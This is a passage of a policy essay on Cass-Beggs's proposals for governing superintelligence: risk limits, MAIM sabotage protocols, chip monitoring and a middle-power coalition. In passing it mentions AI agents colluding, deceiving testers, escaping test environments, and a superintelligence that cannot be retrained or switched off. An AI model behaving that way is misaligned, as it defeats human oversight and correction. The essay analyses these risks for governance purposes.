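Real systems would not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and their models may share flaws. If all ten could only fail together, the ten-year risk would be closer to 0.1%. But systems that were safe separately might be dangerous in combination. Participants in the Ottawa workshop worried about AI agents colluding, which a limit on each system would not cover.

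A global catastrophe is also far worse than damage to one reactor. The containment building may hold most of the radioactive material, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979, and even a large release leaves most of the world unharmed. Suppose a bad reactor accident killed 10,000 people and an AI catastrophe killed a billion. If the two were equally likely, the expected number of deaths from the AI system would be 100,000 times higher. To make the expected deaths equal, the limit for the AI system would have to be one in a billion a year. Human extinction would need an even stricter limit, since it would also prevent all future generations, whose interests Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the safety protocol to consider. Large benefits might justify a looser limit, but probably not one as loose as the reactor's.

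Nobody can currently show that an advanced AI system meets either limit. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, and they combine those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown. They can also compare the estimates with experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the target, although all five reactors were built before the 1999 report.

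Advanced AI has no comparable record. To rule out a yearly risk above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. Running thousands of copies would accumulate those years faster, but the copies would share the same flaws. Developers also keep replacing their models, and one model's safe record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

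Aviation may be more helpful here. Participants in Ottawa recommended basing AI incident reporting on aviation safety systems, which collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. AI developers could report a model that deceived its testers or escaped from a test environment. These reports could show whether warning signs were becoming more common, and investigators could fix some faults before they did serious harm. The reports would not give the probability of a global catastrophe, since nobody knows how many escapes to expect before a disaster.

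Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the Three Mile Island accident led to a broader rejection of nuclear energy in the United States, and warn that a critical AI failure could lead to a similar rejection of AI. This risk gives AI companies a commercial reason to support safety rules, though each would prefer its competitors to bear the cost of complying.

### Arms control and planned sabotage

Workshop participants recommended arms control agreements among the leading AI powers, including limits on the use of AI in key military decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include limits on military AI in their "no regrets" measures, and name nuclear missile launches as one area where governments may need to restrict AI. A commander who receives a false warning can wait and check it, but two automated systems reacting to each other might start a war before anyone noticed the mistake.

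Participants also suggested that governments consider protocols (agreed procedures, not treaties) for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". If one country tried to race ahead in AI, its rival would respond in proportion and in a way that both sides expected. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include the idea in their own list of "necessary bets", but do not say what the procedures would be. The procedures might, for example, start with a private warning, followed by a cyberattack on a training run and finally an attack on the data centre's power supply.

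The report links this suggestion to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. Under MAIM, a state that bid aggressively for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the three recommend MAIM in the absence of stronger international cooperation on ASI.

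A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, and an attack would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it produces a dangerous system, relying on intelligence about the rival's research. The state could start a conflict by sabotaging an ordinary training run it mistook for a bid for dominance, or it could miss a secret project and fail to stop it. Some workshop participants feared that a country might even launch a nuclear first strike to stop a rival from dominating through ASI. Agreed procedures are meant to make such escalation less likely.

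One participant remarked that mutual assured destruction, without discussion to create assurance, is just mutual destruction. MAIM has the same problem. Rivals can predict sabotage only if they have told each other what would provoke it, so the plan needs some of the cooperation it is supposed to do without. It may not need much. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while they continued to build missiles, and rivals who could not agree to stop developing ASI might still agree on which actions would be intolerable. But MAIM would do little about two rivals who advanced side by side towards a system neither could control, and Cass-Beggs's proposed ban is much better suited to that danger.

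### What could an inspector count?

Nuclear inspectors can track a physical material. A bomb needs at least several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialized plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with each government's records. If several kilograms are missing, they know something may be wrong.

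The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialized chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty's statement of purpose follows Article I of the NPT. It would cover groups of chips with the combined capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100s. It would also require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. If each H100 managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Training a banned model on a group of chips too small for the treaty to cover would therefore be very slow.

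Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which are much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. But a developer in a hurry would need thousands of H100s and a large supply of electricity, which would make it easier to find. Inspectors could also start counting the most advanced chips at the few factories that can make them, whereas many countries have uranium deposits.

A count of chips shows how much computing a site could do, but not whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. A finished model is even harder to track, because someone can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas a theft of plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory. Physics also largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but a limit on training compute has to fall as algorithms improve.

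Inspectors would therefore need to examine the work itself, perhaps through computer logs, electricity use and tests of the resulting models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would require states to cooperate with monitoring of AI facilities, but companies would worry about revealing trade secrets, and armies about revealing military secrets. Some participants in Ottawa suggested using less capable AI agents as monitors. In principle, such an agent could read a rival's logs, report only whether a training run had broken the rules and then delete everything it had read, whereas a human inspector could not promise to forget. Both sides would first need to be confident that nobody had tampered with the agent.

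## Great-power rivalry and the role of middle powers

Inspectors can verify compliance only if governments reach an agreement and admit them. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues named two political obstacles. Polarization within countries could weaken support for any international agreement, and tension between countries could make AI development more competitive, secretive and tolerant of risk, and so harder to control.

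In the United States, polarization alone can stop a treaty, because two thirds of the Senate must approve it and 34 of the 100 senators can therefore block it. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it, and Beijing knows that. Rivalry is probably the harder obstacle, because a government that can't see what its rival is building will tend to assume the worst and hide its own work too.

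### Grounds for hope

Cass-Beggs and colleagues still thought agreement was possible. All states have an interest in avoiding catastrophe. Surveys showed that the public was wary of advanced AI and supported efforts to reduce its risks, which gives politicians a domestic reason to cooperate internationally. The United States and China had both shown interest in keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized significant risks from AI and the need to work together on them.

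The United States and China gave up very little to reach this common ground. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and few generals want software to decide when to launch a nuclear missile. Presidents Biden and Xi went a little further in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would find it much harder to accept a limit on training more capable AI, because they would have to give up something they want.

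Public concern is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people can worry about AI and still vote based on rents and taxes. Governments have also become less focused on safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and a participant in the Ottawa workshop the next month felt that the conversation had moved away from safety.

The shared interest in survival is a better reason for hope. Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to stop seeing AI only as a tool that an enemy might use, because with a rogue ASI "the AI is the enemy". A government that believed this would regard any reckless laboratory, its own or its rival's, as a danger to both countries. Neither AI power behaves as if it believes this yet, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues think a strong shared understanding of the risks has to come first.

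### How his route to agreement changed

In 2024 Cass-Beggs and his co-authors proposed that a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first, but they did not say which states should form it. They hoped that existing negotiations, such as the AI safety summits and United Nations talks, would take up their proposals.

By 2026 Cass-Beggs was planning for the possibility that the AI powers would refuse to cooperate. He and da Mota recommend that all governments, especially those of the AI powers, prepare the building blocks of cooperation while they pursue their own AI plans. If the AI powers are unwilling for now, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements the AI powers could join later.

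According to Trajectory Labs's announcement of his Toronto talk, he would argue for a coalition of "willing middle powers and others" to lead urgent work on global risks from AI. This made the report's fallback his main plan. The announcement doesn't include his arguments, though, and he may have stressed middle powers because he was speaking to Canadians about what Canada could do.

The goal is still a binding agreement that includes the AI powers. Scher and colleagues would start with that agreement, through a coalition led by the United States and China. Those are the two countries whose consent matters most, but nothing can happen until both are ready. Cass-Beggs's coalition could start soon, but it would be writing rules for the United States and China without their involvement.

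Canada has led an effort like this before. In October 1996 its foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 states signed that December. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but members destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave, which shows how hard it is for states to keep to a ban that a threatening neighbour has not accepted.

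An AI treaty of this kind would achieve less at first, because its members would be giving up systems they could not build anyway. It could become more useful later. If training got much cheaper, many more countries could build dangerous models, and the members would already have promised not to. If the United States later imposed strict limits, American companies could not avoid them by moving to Canada or Japan.

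### His proposals for Canada

In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing capacity and C$50 million for an AI safety institute. Cass-Beggs welcomed the institute and suggested that it be scientifically independent but keep in close contact with national security officials. He also suggested that it concentrate on the few questions where Canadians could contribute most, have privileged access to Canadian computing power, and be flexible enough to hire the right people.

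Cass-Beggs wanted the institute to study governance as well as technology. It might study, for example, how to prevent one company or country from using AI to dominate the rest, or how to stop rogue actors anywhere from building extremely dangerous systems. A counterpart body inside government would turn the institute's research into policy. It would bring together officials responsible for public safety, national security, innovation, privacy, competition and foreign affairs. He hoped both would exist in time to help Canada prepare for its 2025 G7 presidency.

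Canada launched the institute in November 2024. When Canada hosted the G7 summit the following June, the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about prosperity and adoption.

The institute's budget is also tiny compared with spending in the industry it studies. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, a rate that would use up the institute's original budget in a little over half an hour.

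A small institute can still matter if it has expertise that companies respect. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, when most governments had no access to it. The institute published its evaluation in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's close ties with the United States may also have helped, but Canada has similar ties and could build the expertise without anyone else's permission.

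### Can either AI power accept limits?

In the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Other governments mostly want access to the technology, and fear of losing it makes them less willing to regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues think durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating.

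Cass-Beggs can answer that the United States does have something to gain from a treaty, because American law cannot restrain a Chinese laboratory.

He has not answered the Chinese objection directly, but his position allows a reply. The 2024 paper requires states to cooperate with monitoring and leaves the methods open. Negotiators could start with checks that don't require access to a model's weights, such as counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use. These would miss some violations, and China might refuse them as well. Still, China objects to a particular kind of inspection, and a coalition could usefully spend the next few years developing others.

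The two sides disagree less about timing than it seems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they chose their recommendations without considering whether the proposals were politically feasible today, because they think opinion could shift suddenly. In 2024 Cass-Beggs and his co-authors added that designing measures in advance would make governments less likely to respond to a crisis with rules that did more harm than good.

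The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, as Chatham House points out. States adopted two of them within five months, one on reporting accidents and one on helping the country affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, so diplomats had texts to work from. But neither convention allowed anyone to shut down another country's reactor. An AI crisis might similarly lead to a duty to report escaped agents without bringing a ban on ASI any closer.

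### What could a coalition bargain with?

AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser told them that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have the right bargaining chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition of middle powers, so the remark supports Cass-Beggs's plan if a coalition would have the bargaining chips that Canada lacks.

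The most valuable asset a coalition of middle powers could have is control over computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea most of the fast memory that AI systems need, and Japan many of the specialized materials. If these four governments acted together, they could slow any American or Chinese developer.

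They also have strong reasons not to. Chips are among their most profitable exports, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence. Canada would be asking them to take a risk it could not share, since it has no comparable industry.

A coalition could more easily use its members' buying power. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiating as a bloc could appeal to the interest they share with AI companies in trust and stability. It recommends building on the existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Such a bloc might persuade companies to share test results and warn it about dangerous models. It seems unlikely to persuade them to give up pursuing superintelligence, which they expect to be worth far more than government contracts.

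Canada's contribution would be mainly diplomatic. CIGI's *Should Canada Lead a Global Middle Power Trade, Security and Digital Alliance?* describes the country as a trusted convenor with credibility in Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Indo-Pacific. China may not see Canada that way. When someone at the Ottawa workshop asked what would happen if political change in the United States altered the alliance, some participants thought Canada should simply hope to be on good terms with the United States when it developed ASI. A coalition whose members thought like that would look to China like an American bloc. Bringing in countries such as Brazil and India early would help counter that impression, and Cass-Beggs's phrase "and others" could include them.

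The coalition might also find allies inside the companies. According to BetaKit, another speaker at the June meeting said that people working on frontier models in California were very concerned about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to do more. This is a second-hand account of anonymous opinions, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. But employees who feel this way could give governments information that companies would rather not disclose, and the whistleblower protection that Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend would make this safer.

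### Should middle powers back the United States instead?

A post in Forethought's newsletter gives middle powers very different advice. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing, say, 99 percent of the world's output as a result. He or she therefore argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China and insist on continued access to the best AI in return. They should host data centres, invest in the leading companies and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States refused access, they should be willing to turn to China and sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment.

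As a last resort, allies would have "kill switches" with which they could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. The author also wants any superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries.

The United States might well accept this plan more readily than Cass-Beggs's coalition. Companies like having more customers, and governments that want access to AI would not need to change their priorities. The plan is also realistic about power, since a country will have little influence over Washington without factories, chips or weapons that matter there.

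Cass-Beggs has not replied to the post, but it conflicts with his and da Mota's doubt that anyone could control an ASI built soon. If they are right, middle powers would be helping to speed up a project that endangers them, and access to its products would not make up for the danger. The post's author says that middle powers should demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but adds that a pause would mean giving up a great deal if the risk of losing control were low. The two plans differ mainly because they rest on different estimates of that risk.

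The superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries would be a strange safeguard. The author admits that it would restrain the United States only if Americans could not retrain it, switch it off or replace it with a stronger system. This is very close to what Cass-Beggs means by loss of control. Middle powers would be protecting themselves from American domination by making the system impossible to correct if its designers had made a mistake.

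Governments could combine parts of both plans, because they can use influence over chips to ask for safety limits as well as access. But when Washington offered only one, most would probably choose access.

### Could middle powers force the AI powers to stop?

Another, much tougher proposal is for middle powers to make a binding agreement to prevent ASI without waiting for either AI power. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. If an outsider pursued increasingly dangerous research, the penalties would rise to sanctions, then an embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Because members would all act at once, an AI power could not easily punish one of them alone.

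The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of output, so they would easily meet the economic condition. But they have only about 9 percent of the population, so they would also need India, or several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Many developing countries rely on the United States or China for AI technology, and by joining they would give it up to prevent a danger their governments may not believe is real.

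This plan does address a serious weakness in Cass-Beggs's. An agreement that the AI powers can join later gives them no particular reason to join. Penalties would give them a reason, and the growing disadvantages of staying outside might eventually lead one AI power to join, leaving the other isolated.

The best reply from his position, again an inference, is that threats would worsen the obstacles he began with. A government facing an embargo would have more reason to hide its research and to finish before the embargo did much damage. An embargo would also hurt some members much more than others. Canada sold about three quarters of its exported goods to the United States in 2024, so a trade war would hurt Canada far more than the United States. A military threat would be even worse, since both AI powers have nuclear weapons.

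Cass-Beggs allows for some coercion. The council in the 2024 proposal could impose sanctions, and he and da Mota suggest agreed procedures for sabotage between rivals. But countries would have accepted the council's rules before facing its penalties, and only a country roughly as powerful as its rival could threaten sabotage without risking ruinous retaliation. A coalition of middle powers might reasonably start with open membership and common standards, then add trade restrictions once it was large enough to withstand retaliation. If ASI is only a year or two away, the coalition would not have time to grow that large.

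### The diplomacy of 2026

In January 2026 Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should work together as the old international order broke down, which seemed to offer the political opening such a coalition would need. Fair Observer's *Walking the Middle Way, Together* (2026) welcomed the idea as a counterweight to aggressive superpowers. But the speech was prompted more by American trade pressure and threats to annex Canada than by AI, and a speaker at the June meeting in Ottawa complained that little had come of it.

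The speech's tone could also be a problem for Cass-Beggs, who needs the United States to join eventually. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Middle Powers Club Would Make the World More Dangerous* describes the speech as, in effect, "a call to arms". A club formed to resist Washington would find it harder to offer Washington a treaty on superintelligence.

At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to reopen official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024, according to Chatham House. This improves the prospects for the agreement Cass-Beggs ultimately wants, and if the talks go well, middle powers will have less to lead. If they stall, Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private talks between the two sides, a modest role that would require no leverage.

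Washington also became more willing to supervise its own companies. At the start of June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and companies had reportedly lobbied against a longer period. Later that month, the government stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. These steps weaken the claim that the United States will always shield its industry, though they don't show whether it would accept foreign inspectors.

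According to a CNBC report cited by BetaKit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to protect against AI risks at the G7 summit in France that month, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would include the country with the most advanced developers, and it might serve as the core group that Cass-Beggs and his co-authors had in mind in 2024. But it fits badly with the plan in his Toronto talk, because middle powers would be following the United States. If it left out China, it could also deepen the rivalry he wants to reduce.

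Canada's national AI strategy, which the government published the same month, also fits his plan badly. It leaves out security, which a government that meant to lead the world on superintelligence risks would presumably have included.
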